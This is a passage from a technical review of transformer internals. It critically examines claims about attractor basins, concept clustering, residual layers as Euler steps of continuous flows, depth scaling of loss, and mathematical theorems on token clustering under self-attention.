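Nishikawa and colleagues define a basin by what the remaining layers do with a state. Let $G_k$ be the map from the state entering layer $k$ to the output probabilities. The basin of an output $p$ at that depth is then the set

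$$\{x : D(p,\, G_k(x)) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. At the last layer, this is simply the region where the output step gives nearly the same probabilities. At earlier layers, it depends on every layer still to come.

To find out when the model settles into a basin, they switched off attention's output from layer $k$ onward in Pythia-410M, at every position except the last. They read the next-token prediction at two of the affected positions in the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". The table shows how much the entropy (uncertainty) of each prediction differed from its value in the unmodified model.

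| Attention off from layer | Change at "recognition" | Change at "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 1.85 |
| 12 | 0.53 | 2.37 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 23 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Switching attention off later usually did less harm, but the pattern differed between the two positions. Nishikawa and colleagues take this to mean that the model first selects a basin and then refines the state within it. But switching attention off from layer 1 onward removes it from 23 layers, while switching it off from layer 23 removes it from only one. The harm would therefore decline even if every layer's attention mattered equally and no basin existed. A fairer comparison would switch off attention in a fixed number of layers, say three, at different depths.

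They also compared the two kinds of sublayer, this time switching them off at all positions, and concluded that attention mainly selects the basin while the MLPs refine the prediction within it. Their figures for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when" only partly support this division. When the MLPs were off from layer 4 onward, the normal top prediction fell to rank 112, compared with rank 8 when attention was off. When the change began at layer 10, it fell only to rank 2 without the MLPs and to rank 9 without attention. Switching off attention from as late as layer 16 still changed the top prediction. If states that lead to the same top prediction count as one basin, attention was still helping to select the basin two thirds of the way through the model.

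Nishikawa and colleagues present the tests as exploratory and do not set a numerical tolerance $\varepsilon$, so they do not identify the layer at which selection ends. Even with a tolerance, switching off a component cannot show attraction. That would require displacing states inside an output-defined basin and measuring whether they approach each other before the output step.

### Concept attractors

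Chytas and Singh (2026) make the strongest claim of this kind in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*. They propose that a model's layers act as contractive mappings that draw all prompts about a concept towards a set specific to that concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompts about the same fictional world clustered at layer 24, even when they shared few words. One example is a pair of questions about *The Lord of the Rings*, one on Gandalf and the other on Mount Doom. Clusters for literature appeared at layer 18, for programming languages at layer 19 and for natural languages at layer 27.

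Chytas and Singh state that the average distance between prompts about a concept becomes much smaller than it was before the first layer. If so, this would be evidence that the states converge, because adding the same vector to every state leaves the distances between them unchanged. But they illustrate the clusters with t-SNE plots, which preserve neighbourhoods and not distances, and with cosine similarities. If later layers add a similar "Tolkien" vector to every prompt about Middle-earth, both will show clusters even when no two states have moved closer together. Plotting the unscaled distance between pairs of prompts at every layer would show whether the states converge or only share an added vector.

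To model the process, they fit a single map to each concept,

$$\phi(v) = Mv + t,$$

and apply it repeatedly, choosing $M$, $t$ and the number of repetitions so that the prompts' initial vectors end up near their vectors at the cluster's layer. They also require $M$ to shrink all distances, so the fitted map has an attracting fixed point whatever the model does. A good fit is not evidence of contraction either. With $M = 0$ and $t$ at the centre of the cluster, one application sends every prompt to the centre, and the error is no larger than the spread of the cluster. Any tight cluster would pass this test.

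Fitting a separate map to each concept also hides the fact that the model applies the same layers to every prompt. A dynamical account has to explain how those layers bring prompts about Narnia together, and do the same for prompts about Middle-earth, while keeping the two groups apart. Such behaviour would be partial attraction of the kind that Storm and colleagues measured in their classifiers.

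The clusters are useful even without an attractor. Chytas and Singh used TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget selected facts about fictional authors. They averaged the layer-24 vectors of questions about each author and blocked any answer whose vector was too similar to one of the averages. On the hardest version of the benchmark, this could block more than 90% of the questions about the forbidden authors while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The method only requires states for questions about the same author to point in similar directions at that layer, so it would work equally well if the layers had made them similar by adding a common vector.

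## Whether a trained stack of layers approximates a continuous flow

The experiments above compare states at separate layers. Many descriptions go further and treat the layers as snapshots of a continuous flow, in which the state is also defined between layers, for example at depth 10.5. If this were accurate, results about differential equations would apply to trained models.

### A layer as an Euler step

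A differential equation $dx/dt = v(x,t)$ gives the velocity $v$ of every state $x$ at every time $t$. Over a short time $h$ the velocity barely changes, so

$$x(t+h) \approx x(t) + h\,v(x(t),t).$$

This is the forward Euler step that E recognized in residual networks. Setting $h = 1$ and $v(x,l) = f_l(x)$ gives the layer update. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) uses this interpretation to spread a model's layers over many devices and process them with a method designed for time-dependent equations.

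The unit of time is arbitrary. One can also let the whole stack take one unit, with $h = 1/L$ and $v = L f_l$, and the network computes the same thing. Any update that adds something to a state has this form, so the formula alone cannot show that a network approximates a flow. That depends on the error of each step. Written out further, the exact motion is

$$x(t+h) = x + h\,v + \frac{h^2}{2}\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\,v\right) + \dots$$

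and the Euler step leaves out everything after $hv$. The bracket is the acceleration. The velocity changes partly because time passes and partly because the state moves to a place where the velocity is different. The approximation is good when neither effect amounts to much within one layer.

A single residual layer with $f(x) = -2x$ sends $x$ to $x + f(x) = -x$. Following $dx/dt = -2x$ for one unit of time gives about $0.135x$, which has the opposite sign. Ten layers that each add $-0.2x$ give $0.107x$, and 100 layers that each add $-0.02x$ give $0.133x$. All three networks are Euler schemes for the same equation, but only the deeper two come close to its solution.

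Real layers can take very large steps in some directions. In Farid's measurements of the trained Pythia-70M, a typical layer stretched its most sensitive direction about 21-fold. In one dimension, a layer that adds $20x$ also multiplies $x$ by 21, but following $dx/dt = 20x$ for one unit of time multiplies it by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The measured stretching applies only to very small differences, and Pythia-70M has just six layers, so deeper models may be closer to a continuous flow. But in this model, we cannot expect an equation that uses $f_l$ as the velocity throughout layer $l$ to match the network in every direction.

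### Why separate weights do not rule out a flow

A differential equation can depend on time, so it can model layers that each have their own weights. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) writes such an equation for any sequence of layers by holding the weights of layer $k$ constant for one time step, then switching to those of layer $k+1$. The same construction works for layers in random order.

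The solutions of this equation need not pass through the states that the network computes, as the example of $-2x$ shows. But another equation has solutions that do if each $f_l$ changes by less than the distance between its inputs, so that $|f_l(x) - f_l(y)| \le k|x-y|$ with $k < 1$. Suppose that during layer $l$ every state moves in a straight line at constant speed from $x$ to $x + f_l(x)$. After a fraction $t$ of the layer, two states are still at least $(1 - tk)|x-y|$ apart, so they never collide, and each position has a single velocity at any given time. The resulting flow reproduces the network exactly. The jumps in velocity between layers disappear if every state instead slows to a halt at the end of each layer and speeds up again afterwards.

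The claim that the layers follow a time-dependent differential equation is almost uninformative about training, because it holds for every stack of gentle layers, including a shuffled one. It becomes informative if the velocity field must also vary smoothly with depth, so that neighbouring layers do almost the same thing to the same state. For a family of ever deeper networks, this means that the difference between neighbouring velocity fields shrinks to zero. A single model has no such limit, so one has to compare the size of these differences with the size of the updates that the layers add to the state.

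The claim that a trained stack of layers approximates a continuous flow can be tested. If it is true, a copy of a layer should be a good substitute for its neighbour, successive layers should push a state in nearly the same direction, and replacing every step with two half-sized steps should barely change the output.

Sun and colleagues found that giving the middle layers of Llama 2 7B the weights of the centre layer did more harm than leaving them out. If the middle layers followed a smooth flow, the copies should have done less harm, because they would at least keep the state moving in roughly the right direction. Most of the replaced layers were several layers away from the centre, however, so a flow whose direction changes fairly quickly with depth could still fit this result.

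Chen and colleagues' damped repetition of a block is close to the half-step test because it amounts to an Euler scheme with smaller steps. Damped repetition avoided the damage that full-sized repetition caused, but blending in the result of one ordinary pass would hide part of any disagreement with that pass.

### What a flow cannot do

On a line, no flow can send every $x$ to $-x$. To swap places, the states that start at 1 and −1 would have to meet at some moment. From then on they would have the same position and velocity, so they would stay together. (This assumes that the velocity field is Lipschitz in $x$, the usual condition for a differential equation to have only one solution from each state.) A single residual layer with $f(x) = -2x$ can make the swap because it moves each state in one jump, with no intermediate positions.

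Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, trained 300-layer networks to compute $x^2/2$ and $-x^2/2$. The first function preserves the order of positive inputs, and its trajectories were smooth and did not cross. The second reverses that order, and its trajectories were jagged and crossed. Great depth therefore does not force a network to behave like a flow when the task requires something else.

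The restriction is weaker in more dimensions. In a plane, a half-turn about the origin takes every $x$ to $-x$ without any two states meeting. In any number of dimensions, a flow still cannot merge two different states or turn a shape into its mirror image. A spare coordinate makes the mirror image possible, just as one can flip a flat paper shape by lifting it off the table. A transformer's state has thousands of coordinates, so these restrictions probably rule out little that a language model needs to do.

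The Jacobian of a flow's map always has a positive determinant, so a negative determinant at any state would prove that a layer is not an exact step of a flow, though a positive one would not prove that it is. Paths that cross in a two-dimensional plot don't rule out a flow, because the plot shows only projections of the paths.

### Early results on image classifiers

Most of the early work on this question concerned residual networks for images. Sander and colleagues analysed networks of the form

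$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{1}{L} f_l(x_l),$$

and compared them with differential equations whose velocity field passes smoothly through the $f_l$. They proved that the distance between the network's state and the equation's solution is at most

$$\frac{C}{2L} \cdot \frac{e^K - 1}{K},$$

where $C$ is the largest acceleration and $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the velocity field in $x$. The factor $1/L$ suggests that the distance vanishes as the network gets deeper, but $C$ can grow with $L$. If neighbouring layers always differ by an amount $\delta$, the velocity changes by $\delta$ within a time of $1/L$. The acceleration is then about $L\delta$, and the bound stays at $\delta/2$ or more however many layers there are. The bound also grows exponentially with $K$, so it says little about fields that stretch distances strongly.

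Two examples in the paper show that the gap can persist. In the first, layer $l$ adds $l/L$ regardless of the state, so the network ends at $x_0 + (L-1)/2$ and the equation at $x_0 + L/2$, a difference of one half at every depth. In the second, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer adds the square of its weight divided by $L$, so the network adds 1 in total. An equation in which the weight moves steadily from 1 to −1 and back adds only $1/3$, because the weight passes through zero.

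In this second example, however, every layer computes the same function, because $1^2 = (-1)^2$. Interpolating between the layers' functions instead of their weights gives a velocity that is always 1, and the gap disappears. Rough weights therefore do not imply that the layers behave differently. This matters for transformers because reordering an MLP's neurons changes its weight matrices but not its function.

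Sander and colleagues also proved a positive result for purely linear layers, $f_l(x) = \theta_l x$. If the initial loss is small and neighbouring layers start with weights within about $1/L$ of each other, the weights stay that close throughout training, and the network approaches a differential equation at the rate $1/L$. The weights stay close because each layer's update depends on the state entering it and the error signal coming back from later layers. Both barely change across one layer, so neighbouring layers receive nearly the same update.

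They tried to use the connection to save memory during training by running networks backwards, recovering each state from the next by subtracting the layer's addition, evaluated at the later state. This failed for the 23-block stage of a standard 101-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but it worked in much deeper networks. Success does not show that the layers form a smooth flow, though, because the reconstruction error is small whenever each layer's addition is small and changes little with the state, even if neighbouring layers are very different.

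Marion, Wu and colleagues extended the positive result to nonlinear layers in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (2023). They assumed a smooth activation function (the simple nonlinear function inside each layer) and initial weights that are the same at every layer or vary smoothly with depth. Under these assumptions, the weight matrices of neighbouring layers differ by less than a constant divided by $L$ for any fixed length of training, and the trained network approaches a differential equation as $L$ grows.

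Practitioners usually draw each layer's initial weights independently. Marion and colleagues compared the two kinds of initialization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They picked individual weights at random and judged by eye whether each one varied smoothly across the trained layers.

| Activation function | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
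| None (identity) | Same at every layer | 59.8% | Yes |
| None (identity) | Independent | 59.6% | No |
| GELU (smooth) | Same at every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU (smooth) | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU (has a corner) | Same at every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU (has a corner) | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Training kept the weights smooth in depth only when they started smooth and the activation function had no corner. The rough GELU network was 5.8 points more accurate than the smooth one, so these networks did not need smoothness to do well. Starting all layers with the same weights may have reduced accuracy for reasons other than smoothness, such as less initial variety among the layers.

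Bayer, Friz and Tapia (2022) had already found rough weights in *Stability of Deep Neural Networks via Discrete Rough Paths*. They trained a 128-layer residual network on handwritten digits and added up its weights layer by layer. The running total looked like Brownian motion, the erratic path of a particle under random pushes. Independent initial weights produce such a path, and training did not seem to smooth it. Unlike the length of a smooth path, the length of a Brownian path grows without limit as one samples it more finely, so stability estimates that rely on a bounded length become useless for very deep networks of this kind. Bayer and colleagues derived others that still hold.

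### Averages can be smooth when weights are not

More recent theory shows that a network can approach a flow even when the weights in neighbouring layers are unrelated. In *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, Gibson and Reisinger (2026) studied transformers with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads per layer and independent initial weights, trained with AdamW, the optimizer used for most large language models. In their model, each layer averages its heads' outputs and multiplies the average by $1/L$. They proved that, as $L$ and $H$ grow, the states approach the solution of a differential equation. The velocity at each depth is an average over the distribution of head weights at that depth. This distribution varies continuously with depth, even though individual heads differ from layer to layer.

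The limit depends on how the size of each layer's addition scales with the number of layers, $L$. Suppose each addition has a random part that is independent of the other layers'. If these parts have size $1/L$, their sum is only about $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$, which vanishes as the network gets deeper. If they have size $1/\sqrt{L}$, their sum stays at about 1, and the limit is a stochastic differential equation, in which random pushes act at every moment. Farid also notes that convergence to a differential equation depends on both the initialization and the scaling.

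An ordinary transformer has no fixed factor of $1/L$ in its layer update, so one has to measure how its additions change with depth. The theorem also leaves out MLPs, normalization and causal masking. Its bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $L^{-1} + L^{-1/3}H^{-1/2}$, but unknown constants multiply these terms, so it gives no guarantee for a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, for example. The main lesson for trained models is to look at what the layers do to the state rather than at plots of single weights.

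### Whether successive layers push the same way

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, did this for trained language models. They consider three ways in which a model might use its depth:

- In compositional assembly, successive layers build increasingly abstract features out of earlier ones.
- In procedural assembly, the layers are small steps along a smooth path, as in a flow.
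- In ensemble averaging, many layers each make a rough estimate of the same overall change and add a fraction of it, so that their errors partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues ran 4,800 web documents, about two million tokens, through Pythia-410M and measured the angle by which each layer turned each token's vector. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by a similar angle, roughly 26 degrees. The vectors of the remaining 0.4% nearly stopped turning early in the stack, and the ones they inspected belonged to the first tokens of documents.

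In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vectors less, approximately in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If later layers of a deep model added new levels of abstraction, one would expect its early layers to do the same work as those of a shallow model, and simple inputs to finish early. Liu and colleagues therefore reject compositional assembly for most layers. (Deeper Pythia models tend to be wider too, so depth may not be the only cause of the smaller angles.)

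Both a smooth flow and ensemble averaging would produce small, even steps. To distinguish between them, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the additions made by consecutive layers. On a smooth path with short steps, these additions should be almost parallel, because the velocity has little time to change. In Pythia the angles were typically large, so neighbouring additions were only weakly correlated. Models from the Qwen2.5 and OPT families gave similar results.

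The size of the turns supports the same conclusion. In Pythia-410M, the vector turns 0.45 radians at each of 22 middle layers, or about 9.9 radians in total. That is more than three times the angle between opposite directions, so the vector turns much further than it needs to reach its final direction.

Layers can follow a smooth path on average even when single layers are only weakly correlated. Suppose each layer's addition is the sum of a part that changes slowly with depth and an independent error with $r$ times its squared length. The cosine of the angle between neighbouring additions is then about $1/(1+r)$. If $r$ is 9, the cosine is 0.1 and the additions look nearly unrelated. But averaging over nine layers divides $r$ by nine, which raises the cosine between neighbouring averages to 0.5. Gibson and Reisinger describe this situation, in which a flow emerges only after averaging. Repeating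 Liu and colleagues' measurement on groups of layers would show whether such a path exists, though only very deep models have enough layers for several groups.

For the same reason, ensemble averaging is more compatible with a flow than it sounds. If every layer estimates the same overall change, the average motion has constant velocity, which is the simplest kind of flow. Under ensemble averaging, however, the individual layers do not follow this flow closely.

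It also explains why copying a layer hurt the model in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The errors of different layers partly cancel, but when one layer is repeated, its errors add up in the same direction. If a layer's own error is larger than the part it shares with its neighbours, copying it many times does more damage than omitting the neighbours. This explanation is also consistent with the finding that models often tolerate the deletion of a middle layer.

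### How the loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues' other evidence comes from how prediction error depends on the number of layers. They assumed that the loss of a language model is a sum of separate terms,

$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{b}{L^{\alpha}} + \frac{c}{D^{\alpha_D}} + e,$$

where $m$ is the width of the residual stream, $D$ is the amount of training data and $e$ is the error that no model can avoid. They fitted this formula to 203 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained to study scaling, after excluding the 40 with the highest loss. The depth exponent $\alpha$ came out at $1.2 \pm 0.3$. Replacing $L$ by $L - 2$, on the grounds that the first and last layers do something different, gave $1.1 \pm 0.2$. The part of the loss that depends on depth thus roughly halves when the number of layers doubles.

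To learn what such an exponent means, they trained student networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate 128-layer teachers. All the networks had MLP layers with skip connections, a width of 32 and no attention. Some teachers used the same weights at every layer, which moves the state along a smooth path. Others had independent weights at each layer, which makes the path resemble a random walk.

The expected exponents follow from adding up errors. If each of $L$ layers makes an independent error of size $s$, the total error is about $\sqrt{L}\,s$, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the total error.

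| What the student does | Error per layer | Total error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages similar layers | $1/L$ | $1/L^{1/2}$ | $1/L$ |
| Follows a smooth path, not yet well trained | $1/L$ | $1/L^{1/2}$ | $1/L$ |
| Follows a smooth path, well trained | $1/L^2$ | $1/L^{3/2}$ | $1/L^3$ |

In the last row, the only remaining error is the acceleration term that an Euler step leaves out, which is proportional to the square of the step size.

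The experiments agreed with these predictions. Students of teachers with independent weights had exponents near 1 under all conditions. Students of smooth teachers had exponents that began near 1 and approached 3 with enough training. When the teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, however, training was so slow that these exponents were still near 1 when it ended.

Liu and colleagues then gave the students a more accurate layer, which takes a trial half-step and uses the result to compute the full step. This is a second-order method for solving differential equations. The exponent rose to about 4 for smooth teachers but stayed near 1 for the others, so the more accurate layer helped only when the teacher was smooth.

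Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers in language models probably work by ensemble averaging, because the models have an exponent near 1 and weakly correlated additions. They suggest that a smooth flow may not be able to model next-token prediction.

An exponent of 1 does not establish whether the layers approximate a smooth path, because a smooth path with imperfect training also gives 1. Liu and colleagues dismiss this possibility, arguing that a converged model would have an exponent of 3. But language models may not have converged. They often have to predict sharply peaked distributions, the condition under which the smooth students failed to converge, and developers usually stop training when the computing budget runs out.

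The fit is also less certain than its small errors suggest. Width and depth grew together in the Chinchilla models, with depth roughly proportional to $m^{0.67}$. A depth term with exponent 1.2 therefore falls like $m^{-0.8}$ across these models, which is hard to separate from the fitted width term, which falls like $m^{-0.98}$. Refitting the formula to 200 random resamples of the data gave a mean depth exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02, which differs from the main estimate in both value and precision. Both estimates are far from 3, but both depend on the assumption that width and depth contribute separate terms, which Liu and colleagues proposed but did not derive.

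The angles between successive additions are not decisive either. They were also large in students of smooth teachers, though smaller than in the other students. Liu and colleagues mention limited training and symmetries of the network as possible reasons. So the large angles in Pythia show that its layers do not take clean Euler steps, but a network that has learned a smooth transformation can have them too.

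Finally, averaging may take place only within groups of layers, with each group doing a different job. When Pythia-12B completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", one group of layers seems to retrieve facts about the building and a later group to extract the city. Liu and colleagues found these groups by corrupting the building's name and then restoring the original state at one position and layer at a time. They accept that their results are compatible with a weaker form of composition, between groups. This example is a single prompt in a single model, since the smaller Pythia models did not know the answer.

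A stronger test would be to train two sets of language models, one with ordinary layers and one with second-order layers, at several depths and a fixed width. A higher exponent for the second-order models would be good evidence of a smooth path.

### Transformers built as differential equations

A transformer can also be designed so that its weights vary smoothly with depth. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate weights of each layer with functions of a continuous depth $t$. Their model encodes $t$ as sines and cosines, passes these through a small network to get an embedding (of 144 numbers, for example), and maps the embedding linearly to the entries of a weight matrix. An Euler solver then updates the token vectors through depth, taking as many steps as the comparison model has layers.

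Tong and colleagues compared this design with ordinary transformers by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's next-token predictions are (lower is better). On the OpenWebText dataset, the design scored 17.67 against 17.85 for a 24-layer GPT model, and 9.68 against 10.17 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. On the smaller WikiText-103 dataset, a model that used the same weights at every layer did much worse, scoring 36.27, compared with 22.87 for an ordinary GPT of the same size and 22.84 for the new design.

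These results show that a transformer can predict text well when its weights are a continuous function of depth, provided that the weights do change with depth. But the version comparable to the 345-million-parameter GPT has up to 1.86 billion parameters, because the map from the embedding to the weights is so large. Its forward pass takes about as much computation as GPT's, since it computes the weights once and then uses them like any others.

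A continuous function of depth can still change abruptly from one layer to the next. With 24 layers and an embedding of 144 numbers for each, the embeddings can be linearly independent, in which case the linear map from embeddings to weights could give each layer any weights. The good scores therefore do not show that slowly varying weights are sufficient. The trained weights provide better evidence. Tong and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the matrices that determine where each head attends and what it copies changed smoothly with depth.

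In ordinary transformers, the same eigenvalues showed no clear pattern over depth, which is some evidence that training does not produce a smooth flow unless the architecture encourages one. However, heads in an ordinary transformer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 3 of one layer has no particular relation to head 3 of the next, and comparing heads by number could miss an orderly change. The success of Tong and colleagues' model does not show whether ordinary transformers change in an orderly way, because two networks can predict text equally well through different computations.

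If a model follows a differential equation closely, it should give nearly the same output when the solver takes more and shorter steps. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 18 steps, then fine-tuned it on a different dataset with 9, 12, 18 or 24. When the fine-tuning made only restricted changes to the weights, the versions with 12, 18 and 24 steps all did better than a 24-layer GPT. Because the fine-tuning came after the change in step count, this shows that the model adapts easily to a new step size. Comparing the outputs before any fine-tuning would test how closely the model follows the equation.

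## Theorems on token clustering and the assumption of shared weights

The strongest mathematical results about attractors in transformers concern a simplified model with continuous, unlimited depth. In this model, the tokens of a prompt are particles that pull on each other, and the theorems describe where the particles end up.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, start from an equation whose weights may depend on the depth $t$:

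$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle Q(t)x_i,\,K(t)x_j\rangle}\,V(t)\,x_j\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$, which always has length 1, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The matrices $Q$ and $K$ determine how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$, and dividing by $Z_i$, the sum of the exponentials, makes the attention weights sum to one. The matrix $V$ multiplies the source tokens' vectors. $\beta$ sets how selective attention is. At $\beta = 0$ all tokens get the same weight, and at large $\beta$ nearly all the weight goes to the best matches. $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the velocity that points along $x_i$, which keeps the token on the surface of a sphere and so stands in for normalization. The equation has a single attention head and no MLP.

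Most of the theorems concern the case in which $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the identity matrix at every depth:

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\langle x_i,\,x_j\rangle}\,x_j\right).$$

Each token then moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens. With only two tokens, at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the equation reduces to

$$\dot{\theta} = -\frac{2\sin\theta}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}.$$

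Two perpendicular tokens approach each other at 57 degrees per unit of time when $\beta = 0$, but at only about 0.005 degrees when $\beta = 10$. The rate is so low at $\beta = 10$ because each token attends almost entirely to itself, and $P_{x_i}$ cancels a token's pull on itself.

### What the theorems prove

The main theorem, as Rigollet (2025) states it in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, holds for any number of tokens, any $\beta \ge 0$ and vectors of at least three dimensions. From almost every starting arrangement, all the tokens converge to a single point as depth goes to infinity. The exceptions have probability zero for a random start. (A later proof covers two dimensions.)

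The proof uses an energy,

$$E = \frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\langle x_i,\,x_j\rangle}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \sum_i Z_i\,|\dot{x}_i|^2,$$

which is greatest when all the tokens coincide and rises whenever any token moves. A theorem of Łojasiewicz then guarantees that every trajectory converges to a stationary point, where the energy has zero slope. At every stationary point where the tokens have not all merged, some direction leads uphill, so these points are saddles, and only a set of starts with probability zero leads to them. Each assumption has its own place in this argument:

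| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Same weights at every depth | The energy has to be one fixed function for its rise to force convergence |
| $V$ symmetric and equal to $Q^\top K$ | Attention has to move the tokens uphill |
| Identity matrices | The unmerged stationary points have to be saddles |
| No MLP | An MLP could push the tokens back downhill |
| Unlimited depth | The tokens reach a stationary point only in the limit |

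The conclusion can fail once the weights vary between layers. Let $V$ alternate between the identity and minus the identity from layer to layer, with each layer acting for one unit of time. Every second layer then exactly reverses the motion of the layer before it, so the tokens return to their starting arrangement every two layers, however deep the model is.

A second result, which has weaker assumptions, is that tokens converge to a point exponentially fast if they all start in one open hemisphere. Independent random tokens almost surely do so when there are no more tokens than dimensions. If the centre of the hemisphere is taken as the north pole, the southernmost token can't move south, because every token that pulls on it is at least as far north. This argument requires $V$ to be the identity and the attention weights to be positive, but puts no condition on $Q$ and $K$. Geshkovski and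 colleagues prove the result for any fixed $Q$ and $K$, and the argument should extend to ones that change with depth, provided the attention weights stay above some positive minimum. Changes in $V$ are therefore more likely to prevent clustering than changes in $Q$ and $K$.

However, the guaranteed rate is slow. For ten tokens and $\beta = 1$, the proof guarantees only that the remaining gap halves about every 100 units of time once the tokens are near their limit. The true rate may be much faster, but if one layer counts as one unit, the bound does not guarantee clustering within a 24-layer model.

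Other versions of the model have different outcomes. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), the tokens are not confined to a sphere, and they gather towards the corners of a polytope when $V$ is the identity. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves clustering for models in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. When $V$ is the identity in such a model, the first token never moves, and the second can only move towards the first.

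Geshkovski and colleagues observed clustering in a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, which uses the same weights at every layer. For one paragraph from Wikipedia, the inner products between tokens moved towards 1 over the model's 24 layers, and got closer to 1 when the number of layers was 48. This supports the theory in a model that meets its main assumption, but it isn't evidence about models with unshared weights.

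### Clusters that last a long time

A model that merged all its tokens would lose the differences between them. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that the tokens can first stay in several clusters for a very long time, which is an example of metastability. Their theorem assumes that the tokens start in a few small, well-separated caps on the sphere. A cap contains the vectors whose inner product with its centre is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be the largest inner product between vectors in different caps, after doubling $\varepsilon$ to leave some room for movement. The separation condition is

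$$1 - \alpha - 8\varepsilon - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon} > 0.$$

From some time $T_1$ to a later time $T_2$, the tokens of each cap are then exponentially close together, and no token leaves its enlarged cap before

$$T_2 \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}.$$

The clusters persist because tokens in different caps barely attend to each other. The waiting time therefore grows exponentially with $\beta$.

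The condition is demanding, requiring $\beta$ above about 19 for ten tokens in caps with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ around perpendicular centres. The paper illustrates the theorem with five tokens on a circle at $\beta = 4$, where two clusters form by time 9 and last until about 356. But no choice of caps satisfies the condition for those values, because $1-\alpha$ is at most 2 and the terms subtracted from it total at least 2.09. Metastability thus seems to occur well beyond the cases the theorem covers.

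In a model of finite depth, how long clusters take to form matters as much as how long they last. The theorem's upper limit on $T_1$ is always more than $2n$, which is 2,000 units of time for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Clusters may form much sooner, as they did in the simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee that they form before the last layer of a real model.

### When the weights change with depth

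One part of the theory holds even when the weights differ between layers. If all the tokens have the same vector, they still have the same vector after any layer, because attention averages identical vectors and the MLP applies the same function to each token. The set of fully merged states is therefore invariant under every layer, although an individual state in the set almost never is. The open question is whether layers with different weights still bring other states closer to this set.

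Massucco, Del Grande and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, extended the energy argument to many heads with weights that vary over depth. The energy then changes both because the tokens move along its slope and because the changing weights reshape it. Only the first effect has a definite sign. Massucco and colleagues proved that if the total change in the distribution of weights over infinite depth is finite, every arrangement the tokens keep returning to is a stationary point of some limiting energy. This conclusion is weaker than the original theorem's because a stationary point need not be a cluster.

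Massucco and colleagues also simulated tokens on an ordinary sphere, using weights they chose by hand. The tokens came to rest when the distribution of weights settled, but neither came to rest nor formed lasting clusters when the weights kept oscillating. For learned weights, they cite numerical experiments by others which suggest that variation over depth may prevent clustering. We can't use the finite-change condition to predict which trained models would have clustering tokens, because the total change over a finite number of layers is always finite.

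*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) models training explicitly. Attention uses the same symmetric matrix $A$ at every depth, while the MLP weights can vary with depth. The MLP weights are trained to minimize a loss on the final tokens plus a penalty on the squared size of those weights. The model has infinitely many tokens, and each receives its own small random noise.

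For deep models, Isobe and colleagues found three phases. Attention first gathers the tokens, the tokens then stay near a clustered state through the middle layers, and the MLPs can drive them away from it near the end. This order arises from the penalty, because opposing attention at every layer would require large weights throughout, while intervening just before the loss is computed incurs a smaller penalty. When the tokens start in the clustered state, a single step of gradient descent is enough to make them leave it in the late layers.

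Isobe and colleagues measure the departure with an energy that is lowest when the tokens cluster around the leading eigenvector of $A$ or its opposite. This energy also rises when a tight cluster moves elsewhere as a whole, so a departure doesn't necessarily mean that the tokens separate. The result on the long middle phase still assumes that the attention weights are the same at every depth, which is not true of ordinary transformers.

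### When every layer is random

Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, completely dropped the assumption of shared weights and studied attention layers whose weights are random and independent across layers and heads, as they are before training. Each layer adds $\eta$ times the average output of its $H$ heads and then rescales every token to length 1. As the steps get smaller and the number of layers $L$ grows, the limit is an ordinary differential equation if $\eta^2 L/H$ shrinks to zero and a stochastic differential equation if it stays near a constant. The randomness is common to all the tokens because they pass through the same layers.

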